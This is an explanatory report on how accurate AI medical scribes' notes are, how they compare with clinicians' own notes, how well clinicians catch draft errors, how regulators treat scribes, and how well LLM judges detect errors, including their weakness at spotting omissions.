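A paired test could measure this effect by changing only what the clinician says and keeping the patient's words the same. For the man with chest discomfort, an actor records the patient's lines once. The tester combines them with three versions of the clinician's part, which differ in one early sentence: "Let's work out what's going on", "I'm a bit worried about your heart", or "This sounds like reflux". The AI scribe then drafts ten notes from each version, because its output can vary even when the input is the same.

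The invented results below give the number of notes, out of ten, whose history included each fact.

| What the patient said | No stated suspicion | Heart suspected | Reflux suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightness on the stairs | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| It eases with rest | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Father had a heart attack at 52 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Burning after meals | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Worse when lying down | 8 | 4 | 9 |
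| Antacids help | 8 | 5 | 9 |

The first three facts point towards the heart and the last three towards reflux. When a fact fitted the stated suspicion, the notes included it 57 times out of 60 (95%). When it pointed the other way, they included it 31 times out of 60 (52%). Each fact counts once on each side of this comparison, so differences in the facts' importance cannot explain the gap. With no stated suspicion, the notes included 53 of 60 (88%). In this example, the clinician's remark made the notes slightly more likely to include supporting facts and much less likely to include contrary ones.

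Every sentence in these notes could be true, so a reviewer checking for false statements would find nothing wrong. A reviewer checking for omissions might decide that the stairs didn't matter in a case of reflux.

The tester should also count invented facts that fit the suspicion, such as "denies pain on exertion", and changes in the order of facts or how certain they sound. A real test would need many different scripts, because ten notes from one conversation mainly show how the scribe handles that conversation.

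The same method works for the other possible causes. To test the effect of the patient's record, the tester would use the neutral recording each time and change only the prefilled problem list, from "angina" to "acid reflux" to blank. Fox and colleagues could not examine this because they gave the products no patient record. To test the effect of billing, the tester could turn a product's coding feature on and off.

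*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used this approach on another summarising task. Rickman took descriptions of 617 older people's care needs from a London council, made a version of each with the person's gender swapped, and had language models summarise both. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma focused more on physical and mental health problems in summaries about men, and more often played down women's needs. Both models date from 2024, but their different results suggest that testers need to check each product separately.

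Rickman also checked the three programs considered for scoring the tone of the summaries, and dropped one that gave different scores to the male and female versions of the same original text. A tester who uses an AI model to count the facts in each note should likewise make sure that the clinician's stated suspicion does not affect the count.

### Should a note lean?

A good note leans somewhat towards the suspected diagnosis. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro describe the note as a tool for clinical reasoning, because clinicians decide what matters and test their hypotheses as they write. A GP who suspects reflux should give more space to the patient's meals than to his sore knee. If the note gave every symptom equal weight, the next doctor could not tell what the GP thought.

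But this argument supports selection by the clinician, and an AI scribe can only guess what the clinician would select. A GP who writes the note has to decide what to do about the tightness on the stairs, and may then reconsider the diagnosis. If the software drops that detail, the GP may never think about it again. The Edinburgh researchers also found reports of clinicians who did not recognise their own notes, which suggests the notes reflected little of their thinking.

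A note can record the clinician's reasoning and still keep the evidence against it. The assessment should change with the clinician's view, so "probably reflux" in one version of the test and "possible angina" in another would both be faithful. The history should stay much the same, because the man said the same things each time. If the history still mentions the stairs, the next doctor can see why the GP suspected reflux and why that might be wrong.

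## Are AI notes worse than the notes they replace?

Clinicians' own notes contain errors too, so an error rate for AI drafts alone cannot show whether AI scribes have made patients' records worse. A few studies have scored both kinds of note for the same visits. Clinicians' notes scored better in the two studies where they wrote from a recording, while AI notes scored better in three small studies where clinicians wrote up their own visits.

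### Clinicians who wrote from a recording

AI notes did worst in the University of Washington study of 11 AI scribes, which Ashok Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran for the Veterans Health Administration, the VA's hospital and clinic system. The five simulated visits covered back pain, chest pain, newly diagnosed diabetes, a pharmacist's consultation and a nurse's follow-up of heart failure. According to NEJM Clinician, three clinicians and all 11 scribes wrote a note from each recording, and six raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The raters used a modified PDQI-9 with ten attributes and a maximum of 50 points.

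The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits. The gap was widest for the noisy back pain visit, at 23.5 points. The Hospitalist reports that the gap was also especially wide when the speakers wore masks. Two of the visits included accented speech, but the study cannot isolate the effect of an accent.

The back pain visit had a large effect on the overall result. HealthDay reports that the AI notes' biggest average deficits were 1.23 points out of 5 for thoroughness, 1.06 for organisation and 1.03 for usefulness. If no other attribute had a larger gap, the average difference in total score was at most about 10.5 points out of 50. Without the back pain visit, it would be at most about 7, assuming each visit counted equally. Noise made the AI result much worse, but it doesn't explain why the clinicians' notes scored higher every time.

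According to The Hospitalist, Reddy and colleagues also could not interpret the results for specific suppliers because of contractual limits. A hospital buys one product, and the average across all 11 doesn't show whether the best one matched the clinicians.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, found a much smaller gap. They tested a scribe made by their employer, Suki, on 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties. One specialist in each field, who had not met the patients, wrote the human notes from the same audio and transcripts. Two blinded reviewers scored each note. The specialists' notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 and Suki's averaged 4.20. The specialists' notes scored higher on accuracy and brevity, and Suki's on thoroughness and organisation.

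The reviewers also found hallucinations in 31% of Suki's notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. Even so, they preferred Suki's note 47% of the time and the specialist's 39%.

A rate of 20% is surprisingly high for doctors who had the transcript in front of them. The reviewers may have counted reasonable inferences as hallucinations, and Fox and colleagues argue that when a standard flags a fifth of physicians' notes, the rate partly reflects the standard itself. The figure also reflects the habits of only five writers. The recordings may have been easier than usual, because Palm and colleagues excluded visits with very poor audio or any information that could identify the patient. Only 126 of the 930 visits they screened qualified.

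### Clinicians who wrote up their own visits

Clinicians normally write notes while also looking after the patient. *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation* (Foo, Tan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to these conditions. Two Australian GPs each saw two actors playing patients and typed notes on a laptop, while four AI scribes listened. Three other GPs watched videos of the consultations and scored all 20 notes out of 50, without knowing that a person had written any of them.

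The GPs' notes scored lowest, averaging 38, while the four scribes averaged 40 to 45. The differences were not statistically significant, and one rater accounted for most of the gap. That rater gave the GPs' notes 27 on average and the scribes' 32 to 44. Another gave the GPs' notes 46, level with the lowest-scoring scribe.

The GPs also lost marks for hallucinations. In one case, a GP said "let's get some blood tests done" and listed specific tests in the note, such as a liver function test. The GP presumably knew which tests to order, so the note may have been correct even though the recording did not support it, whereas an AI scribe that added the same tests would have been guessing.

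In two other small studies, both using real patients, the AI notes again scored higher.

| Study | Visits | How clinicians wrote their notes | Which notes scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | 5 simulated | From a recording | Clinicians', for every visit |
| Palm and colleagues | 97 real | From a recording and transcript | Clinicians', by 0.05 out of 5 |
| Foo and colleagues | 4 simulated | During the visit | AI, but not significantly |
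| *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* | 18 real | In their usual way | AI, by 37.1 to 34.6 out of 40 |
| Groote Schuur Hospital | 49 real | By hand, at the time | AI |

The last row comes from *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*, a preprint from Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa. No one had corrected the AI notes, and the assessors applied the same error categories to both kinds of note.

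Clinicians who write notes from a recording can give it their full attention, but during a visit they have to listen, examine the patient, think and write. The surgical interns whom Treloar and colleagues filmed left out more than a quarter of the major points under that sort of pressure. Studies that use recordings therefore compare AI scribes with clinicians at their best, while in practice AI scribes replace notes written on ordinary working days.

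The evidence for this explanation is thin. The three studies that favoured AI cover only 71 visits in total, and the five studies differ in their products, countries and raters. In the 18 pairs from real appointments, the AI notes were rated better overall despite scoring slightly lower on accuracy.

In a larger paired study, Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all have ties to the supplier they evaluated, compared AI and clinician-written notes for 385 simulated consultations in five countries. Fox and colleagues, who describe this preprint, cite error rates only for the AI notes: 24.4% according to an automated reviewer and 6.2% according to clinicians working without one. Those figures don't show which kind of note was better. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the notes with errors, and missing that many could hide a real difference between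 AI and human notes. Suppose errors affect 40% of AI notes and 30% of human notes, and reviewers spot a quarter of each. They would report 10% and 7.5%, so a real difference of ten percentage points would shrink to 2.5, which could easily look like chance.

### Can raters agree on a good note?

Most of these studies used some form of the PDQI-9, and raters often disagree when they use it. Walker and colleagues (2017) took 220 emergency department notes, some written by human scribes, and had raters score each one twice. A note's score depended more on who rated it than on which note it was. According to Fox and colleagues, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.07, where 0 means the scores were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly.

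The raters in Foo and colleagues' study agreed well on thoroughness (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) and accuracy (0.75), but poorly on freedom from hallucination (0.30) and on how well the note brought the information together (0.08). Foo and colleagues suspect that raters favoured notes resembling their own. Thoroughness may be easier to agree on because a rater who has just watched the video can check whether the note covers a topic.

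Palm and colleagues report high agreement between raters, but their statistic measures how close two raters' scores are. If both raters give nearly every note a 4 or a 5, their scores will be close even if they disagree about which notes are better. One of the cardiology reviewers consistently gave lower scores than the others, but this did not bias the comparison between AI and human notes because the same reviewer scored both.

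Results from unreliable raters can still be useful. When raters are blinded and score both kinds of note, random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. A gap of 23.5 points out of 50, averaged over several notes and raters, is unlikely to be noise, but a gap of 0.05 out of 5 is too small to matter even if it is statistically significant.

Blinding can also fail without anyone noticing. AI notes tend to be longer and tidier than clinicians' notes, so an experienced rater could often guess which is which. The rater might then give the AI note a lower score because they distrust AI, or a higher one because they like full sentences.

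### Human notes as an answer key

Some evaluations score an AI note by how closely it matches a clinician's note on the same visit. That works only if the clinician's note is right. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* checked the clinician-written notes in two public datasets that researchers often use, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, against the transcripts.

All 98 usable notes had at least one material discrepancy. Notes from PriMock57, a set of mock UK GP consultations, averaged 10.7 material discrepancies, and notes from ACI-Bench, a set of simulated US visits, averaged 7.1. Including minor discrepancies, the 53 PriMock57 notes had 1,030 in total. Of these, 56% were missing facts, and 345 were critical, or about 6.5 per note.

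Both human averages are much higher than the 1.1 errors per AI note that Fox and colleagues found with their strict reviewers, on many of the same consultations. But under the lenient instruction, the sampled AI notes averaged 8.9 errors, which falls between the two human averages. This comparison isn't fair either, because the instructions differed and the AI count includes duplicates.

Many of the missing facts were probably deliberate omissions, and the paper acknowledges that its standard is stricter than good clinical practice requires.

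The discrepancies still matter for evaluations that treat human notes as correct. If a clinician forgot to record an allergy and the AI scribe included it, a program comparing the two notes could penalize the AI note for adding it. If both notes left the allergy out, the program would miss the omission.

### What the trials measured

Larger studies in working clinics have mostly measured outcomes other than note quality. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared two products, DAX and Nabla, with usual documentation. Physicians in the two scribe groups used the software in about a third of their 48,349 visits. Nabla cut the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no clear difference. Measures of burnout improved with both products.

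The trial relied on a survey to assess accuracy. Physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. The trial also recorded one mild adverse event. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, gives the trial the top rating for strength of evidence. Random assignment justifies that rating for the results on time and burnout, but a survey of people using scribes cannot show whether their notes had more errors than the control group's.

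Other large evaluations have the same gap. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) reports on a study of five US academic centres that measured time and visit numbers but not documentation quality. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an evaluation at nine NHS sites that relied mainly on timed observation, surveys and interviews. As a useful precaution, software updates were switched off so that the product stayed the same throughout that evaluation.

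Two before-and-after studies looked at the notes themselves. One, published in September 2026, covered several hospitals and measured note quality, documentation time, and the experience of staff and patients. Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) reports that the scribe reduced the documentation burden. The other, *AI-Assisted Clinical Documentation in Routine Danish General Practice*, collected 239 notes from 20 GPs before they started using AI and 236 afterwards. The GPs' ratings of their own notes rose only slightly, from 4.02 to 4.05. Two outside physicians also scored the notes blind.

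Studies like these come closer to what patients experience because they follow clinicians through their normal work. But a quality score cannot replace a check for errors, because someone who reads only the note can tell whether it is clear and looks complete, but not whether the patient really denied chest pain.

In some clinics, AI replaces notes written by human scribes, not by doctors. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits that compared the two kinds of scribe. Notes made with an AI scribe scored about as well as those made with human scribes for adults, but lower for children. Doctors typed more of the note themselves when they used the AI, which may partly explain how well the adult notes scored.

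### Finished notes against finished notes

Nearly all direct comparisons are between uncorrected AI drafts and notes clinicians had finished. Taylor Anderson, who led the test of five products on 14 simulated visits, told The Hospitalist that there was no research on "the postediting note that would actually go into the chart".

Editing could reverse some of the results. In Palm and colleagues' study, 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes contained a hallucination, so clinicians would have to remove the invented content from about 35% of the affected AI notes to match the specialists. In the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, doctors' review roughly halved the remaining significant errors. If clinicians did as well with Suki's drafts, about 16% would still contain a hallucination, fewer than in the human notes. If they caught only one in five, 25% of the drafts would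 still contain one.

Reviewers could settle the question by comparing signed AI-assisted notes with the notes clinicians would otherwise have written, checking both against recordings. A clinician cannot easily write both notes for one visit, since writing the first would affect the second. A trial could instead randomly assign clinic sessions to run with or without an AI scribe, and record every consultation in both groups with patients' consent.

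Reviewers would list the important facts from each recording before seeing the note, then apply one written standard to both groups of notes. The researchers could split each note into separate statements and present them in a common format to hide the source. Audio cannot confirm a silent examination, so they would also need video, an observer or a few questions to the clinician right after the visit.

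Such a trial would need about 240 notes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 31% and 20%, and somewhat more because notes by the same clinician tend to resemble each other. Detecting a difference between 25% and 20% would take about 1,100 in each group. Lukac and colleagues' trial had far more visits than that, so recording and checking a small random sample from each group could have shown whether the scribes made the notes more or less accurate.

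## Do clinicians catch the errors before they sign?

The number of errors from AI scribes that reach a patient's record depends on how well clinicians check the drafts. Regulators in Britain and Australia leave this checking largely to clinicians because they do not class a scribe that only summarises consultations as a medical device.

### What regulators leave to the clinician

In Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples of how this rule applies to scribes. A scribe that summarises a consultation for the clinician to review and correct before saving is not a device. A scribe that suggests diagnoses is one, and so is a scribe that saves its transcript without review and orders tests by itself. Because that last scribe both skips review and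 orders tests, the example doesn't settle whether a scribe that saves unreviewed notes but orders nothing is a device.

Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on its purpose, not on evidence that clinicians catch its errors. But all five examples of scribes that are not devices include a clinician's review, and device law does not require the makers of such scribes to prove that the notes are accurate. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS leaders co-signed by the MHRA's chief executive, holds users responsible for that review and tells organisations to consider the risk of automation bias.

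The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that this approach puts the burden on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. It also warns that similar products could face different rules because of how their makers market them. In one of the MHRA's own examples, a scribe identical to the ordinary one becomes a device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis". *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found 118 scribes on the market in November 2025, before the guidance came out. Makers explicitly claimed device status for only nine of them.

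The TGA, the Australian regulator, draws almost the same line between scribes that are medical devices and those that are not, and tells health professionals that they are responsible for verifying what goes into the record. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports that the TGA reviewed 12 widely used scribes. Eight had functions likely to make them medical devices, two were unlikely to be devices, and the TGA needed more information about the other two. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reports that a TGA official said in August that the agency was moving to compliance action and had found a lack of monitoring controls.

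The United States is at an earlier stage. On 18 August 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says it is for discussion only and is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper outlines a way of judging risk that would depend partly on how independently a device acts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. The firm advises makers of documentation tools that also generate clinical content to check again whether the FDA regulates those tools.

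GAO likewise says the scribe's summary is for the clinician to check for accuracy. But it also says that few independent studies have evaluated these tools' accuracy, and that policymakers need more information about their performance before they can decide how much oversight is appropriate.

### Why reading a draft differs from writing a note

Even diligent doctors can develop automation bias. A doctor whose last 20 drafts were fine has learned that close reading rarely finds anything, and it is reasonable to check a reliable tool less than an unreliable one. Automation bias means checking less than the tool's real error rate warrants. Doctors can easily misjudge that rate because they only know about the errors they noticed.

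Writing a note also makes clinicians ask themselves questions that a finished draft seems to have answered. In the case of the patient with a cough who was taking ramipril, a GP writing the examination section would have to think about what they examined, and would have no reason to mention the throat unless a template or habit supplied it. A GP reading "Throat normal" in the AI draft has to doubt an ordinary sentence. The missing streak of blood is even harder to catch. A GP writing the history would go back over the conversation and might remember the blood, but a GP reading the draft sees a history that already seems complete.

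By the end of a busy morning, the draft may also be clearer than the GP's own memory. A GP who vaguely remembers the patient mentioning something else may trust the tidy draft instead. One GP who answered the survey in *Ambient AI in primary care* complained that a scribe "makes every consult look the same", which made reviewing the notes less meaningful.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

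Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting some and counting how many remain after review. Biro and colleagues did this in a separate 2025 experiment with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 simulated messages with draft replies. Four of the drafts contained an error, and the physicians could edit any draft before "sending" it.

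*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports on 20 physicians who received four faulty AI drafts, with errors that were either false statements or potentially harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. For each draft, 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix the error adequately. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. If that range describes the four drafts separately, between four and eight physicians per draft edited the message without adequately fixing the error.

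According to PcMED Project's summary, 90% of the physicians nevertheless agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. Clinicians' satisfaction with a tool is therefore poor evidence that they are catching its errors.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which is surprising because omissions ought to be harder to see. This is possibly because the physicians could compare the draft reply with the patient's message and notice that it had ignored a symptom. A clinician who signs a scribe's note usually has to check it against their memory of the conversation. The experiment included only four errors, so the similarity could also be due to chance.

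The experiment measured how often errors got through, but all the physicians worked from drafts. It therefore cannot show how many of the same mistakes they would have made in replies they wrote themselves, or how many of the missed errors were due to automation bias.

It is also uncertain how well the result applies to notes. Clinicians should have an advantage with notes because they were at the visit and may recognise a false statement from memory, whereas the patients in the experiment were fictitious. But a note is usually longer than a message, so an error may be easier to miss. The physicians in the experiment could also have been less careful because the patients weren't real, or more careful because they knew researchers were studying them.

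Clinicians also treat message drafts differently from draft notes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used the drafts only 19.4% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that use was low in real clinics and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. A clinician who dislikes a draft message can delete it and type two lines, but one who deletes a scribe's note has to write the whole note from memory. Clinicians therefore have more reason to keep a mediocre note than a mediocre message.

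### How much clinicians edit

Most clinicians change only a small part of a scribe's note. In Taylor's pilot, the supplier measured edits for 960 notes, and the physicians changed a median of 9% of the words. They signed 143 notes (14.9%) without any edits. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a three-month pilot in Hawaii. Clinicians rated 494 of their own notes and said 21.1% needed no edits and 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. They rated 76 notes (15%) no better than "somewhat" accurate.

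A physician who leaves a draft unedited may have read it and found nothing to change. If the 143 unedited notes in Taylor's pilot had been as likely to raise a concern as the drafts the physicians rated (32%), about 46 of them would have gone into the record with a fault. The true number could well be lower, because physicians presumably left the best drafts unedited.

The amount of editing is also a poor measure of whether the clinician fixed the errors. Restoring the word "null" before "demyelination" would remove a false diagnosis with a one-word edit. A physician could rewrite half of another note for style and leave the wrong dose in it. Neither pilot compared signed notes with recordings, so neither can show how many errors remained. In Hawaii, the researchers assessed safety through the same clinician review that served as the safeguard, so an error that a clinician overlooked would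 also be missing from the results.

GPs' accounts of their own habits vary just as widely. Among the 141 scribe users in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes, while 16% said they corrected 10% or fewer. In the same group, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. If their scribes made errors in 43.4% of notes, the rate Fox and colleagues found in recorded UK GP consultations, the GPs who corrected 10% or fewer would be leaving errors in at least a third of their notes. These GPs may correct few notes because their products are more accurate than that, or because they rarely look for errors.

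Time pressure makes thorough review difficult. Among frequent users in Hawaii, average time on notes fell from 7.1 to 5.6 minutes per appointment, while the average note grew by 7% to 6,121 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. Reading that much at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute takes just over four minutes, which leaves about a minute and a half to think about what is missing and make corrections. Clinicians may skip some of the text, such as test results or other imported material, but the calculation suggests that many do not read every line.

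### How many errors would remain

Suppose 30% of drafts contain an error, close to the 31.3% that Fox and colleagues found. If clinicians fully correct 60% of those drafts, the other 40% are signed with an error, which is 12% of all notes (0.30 × 0.40). The 60% is an assumption, and Biro and colleagues' experiment suggests it may be too high. The table shows the results for a range of error and correction rates.

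| Drafts with an error | Review corrects a third of them | Review corrects half | Review corrects 60% | Review corrects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| 70% | 47% | 35% | 28% | 7% |

The 5% row is close to the share of drafts in which Taylor's physicians saw a risk of serious harm, and the 70% row matches the share with any error in Biro and colleagues' scribe test. Of the catch rates, a third is roughly what the physicians achieved in the message experiment, and a half is roughly what doctors achieved when they reviewed dictated notes. In the 30% row, a GP who sees 25 patients a day would sign about five notes with an error each day if review corrected a third of the faulty drafts, and fewer than one if it corrected 90%.

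This calculation is too optimistic if faulty drafts tend to have more than one error. The 177 notes with errors in Fox and colleagues' study averaged between 1.5 and 3 distinct errors each. Suppose every faulty draft has two, and the clinician has a 60% chance of catching each. If catching one is independent of catching the other, the chance of catching both is 36%, so 19% of signed notes would still have an error, not 12%. In practice, a clinician who reads carefully enough to catch one error is more likely to catch the other, so the share would probably be between 12% and 19%.

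The error rate and the quality of review may also affect each other. If a supplier halves the share of faulty drafts from 30% to 15%, and clinicians still correct 60% of them, the share of signed notes with an error falls from 12% to 6%. But clinicians who see fewer errors may check less carefully. If they correct only a third of the faulty drafts, 10% of signed notes will have an error, and most of the benefit of the better software will be lost. The size of that drop in corrections is hypothetical, but a health service that upgrades its scribe can't assume that clinicians will review drafts as carefully as before.

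### What could help the reviewer

Supply Ontario agreed to explore making clinicians confirm that they have reviewed each note before they can sign it. This makes responsibility clearer, but a signature already means that the clinician approves the note, and some doctors in the dictation study signed notes that still had blanks. A confirmation box gives the clinician no new information about what might be wrong, and after a few hundred notes, clicking it could become a habit. It is also much closer to a warning than to a change in design. The MHRA tells device makers to reduce risk through design first and calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction.

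Linking each line of the note to the matching part of the transcript helps the clinician check the note. In the cough example, "Throat normal" would have no matching passage, which should make the GP suspicious. But the true line "Chest clear" would have none either, and a clinician who sees many such false alarms may learn to ignore them. The links would not expose the wrong ramipril dose. They would not reveal the missing blood either, because the note has no line about it.

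Links also work only while the supplier keeps the recordings and transcripts they point to. The product in the Hawaii pilot deleted both after 30 days, according to Harvey and colleagues. That is long enough for sign-off but not for a doctor who questions the note a year later.

Highlighting the riskiest parts of a note could direct a clinician's limited attention to allergies, medicines, doses and diagnoses. Errors about allergies and medicines were the largest group in Fox and colleagues' study, so these are sensible places to start. Highlighting could also expose omissions, for example if every note has an allergy field and the software highlights it when it is empty. The TGA lists identifying empty fields as an administrative function, so a supplier could probably add this feature in Australia without turning its scribe into a medical device. However, clinicians may read only the highlighted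 parts and pay even less attention than before to an invented examination elsewhere in the note.

Protected time for review would in principle help with every kind of error, but it uses up the time that scribes are supposed to save. Frequent users in Hawaii saved about a minute and a half per appointment, so one extra minute of checking would take up about two-thirds of that. Review time would probably be most useful straight after the visit, because by the end of the day the clinician is less likely to remember what the draft leaves out.

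Patients can check notes too. The Next Web reports that Healthwatch England proposes telling patients when a clinician uses a scribe and giving them their notes to check, though the article also calls patients the people least equipped to know what a note should say. That is true of the findings of a chest examination, but the woman with the cough knows better than anyone whether she mentioned blood. She would usually see the note after the GP had signed it, so she could correct the record but not always before another clinician had acted on the error.

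A version of the planted-error experiment could test these aids on clinical notes. Clinicians would see actors playing patients, then review draft notes of their own visits about an hour later. The researchers would first correct the drafts against video of the visits, then plant omissions, insertions and wrong doses. They would randomly assign clinicians to review with transcript links, highlighted fields, extra time or no aid, and count the errors that remained in the signed notes. They should also count the true statements that clinicians wrongly removed, because an aid that makes clinicians too suspicious could make some notes worse.

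## Can a second AI model check the notes?

A second AI model can check notes that no clinician has time to reread. The model, known as an LLM judge, gets the transcript, the note and instructions to look for errors. It returns a verdict, a score or a list of problems. A simple judge costs about half a cent per note, so a health service could afford to run one on every consultation.

### Testing a judge with known errors

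Researchers need notes with known errors to learn what a judge misses. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by the team that tested the three commercial scribes, describes 500 pairs of notes made for this purpose. The two notes in each pair are identical except for one error.

Clinicians' notes had errors too, so the researchers had a language model list the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. They then used further AI checks to look for items that were unsupported, trivial or missing. In a test on consultations for which people had already written fact lists, this method recovered 646 of 650 facts. The researchers used each list to repair the note, then made a flawed copy by removing, adding or changing one fact.

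Facts were hard to remove completely. In the repaired notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed, mostly because some of it remained or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers therefore also made pairs in which they deliberately left part of the fact, or a second mention of it, in the note. The main test used 293 pairs with an omission, 202 with an addition or alteration, and the 112 clean notes they came from.

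The judges were scored in two ways. The first, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 on average. The second uses the detection rate (the share of flawed notes the judge flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of clean notes it flags). These are more practical measures because a clinic has no clean copy to compare with.

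### Good at additions, poor at omissions

The researchers tested eight simple judges. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also looked for missing information. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and ran either once or eight times. Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The table shows three of the eight judges.

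| What the judge did | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Checked support and completeness, yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Checked support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

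Asking the judge to look for missing information made it flag more notes, but many of the extra flags were on complete notes. A judge that flags a third of complete notes would soon exhaust the people who have to follow up.

Rewording the judge's instructions helped only a little. The researchers' company uses a judge whose instructions say that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes. An automated search for better prompts produced no gains that carried over to new notes. The researchers also ran two of the eight designs on a Gemini model, and both showed the same gap, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

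Other evidence supports both parts of this result. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes 13,070 statements taken from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by clinicians and some by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each statement as supported by the patient's record, not supported or not addressed, and the majority usually decided the label. According to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*, the team's checking system, VeriFact, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements, compared with 88.5% agreement between clinicians.

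That does not make the software a better judge than a clinician, because a majority vote evens out individual differences in judgment and is easier to agree with than another individual. VeriFact checks only statements already in the text, so it cannot find omissions. It compares those statements with the existing record, so it could not confirm something a patient said for the first time that day.

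*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly poor results for omissions on a different task. The researchers asked three models whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out anything important, and compared the verdicts with clinicians' judgements. The models scored 0.49 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers.

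Even when the AI judge and the clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted one about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A test that compared only their verdicts would have counted this case as agreement.

### Why a gap is hard to find

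Language models also fail to notice missing text outside medicine. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model averaged 71 out of 100 on a scale that penalises both missed lines and lines wrongly reported as missing.

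The researchers then inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code instead of removing lines. GPT-4.1-mini scored about 99 at finding lines added to poems, but 30 at finding missing ones. These models date from early 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the 2026 tests of judges on clinical notes found much the same pattern.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each piece of text to the others. The model can compare an added line with the original, but a missing line leaves no text in the copy for attention to relate to the original. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder, which supports this explanation.

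Someone must already know what is missing from a clinical note to put placeholders in it. A note is also harder to check than a poem, because it paraphrases the conversation and is supposed to leave most of it out.

### List the facts, then look for each one

The fix is to replace one vague question with many specific ones. In the earlier example of the woman with a cough, a judge prompted with "Is anything important missing?" has to detect that a tidy note omits the blood. If the judge first lists the facts in the transcript, one of them will be "coughed up a streak of blood once". It can then check the note for that fact and find it missing.

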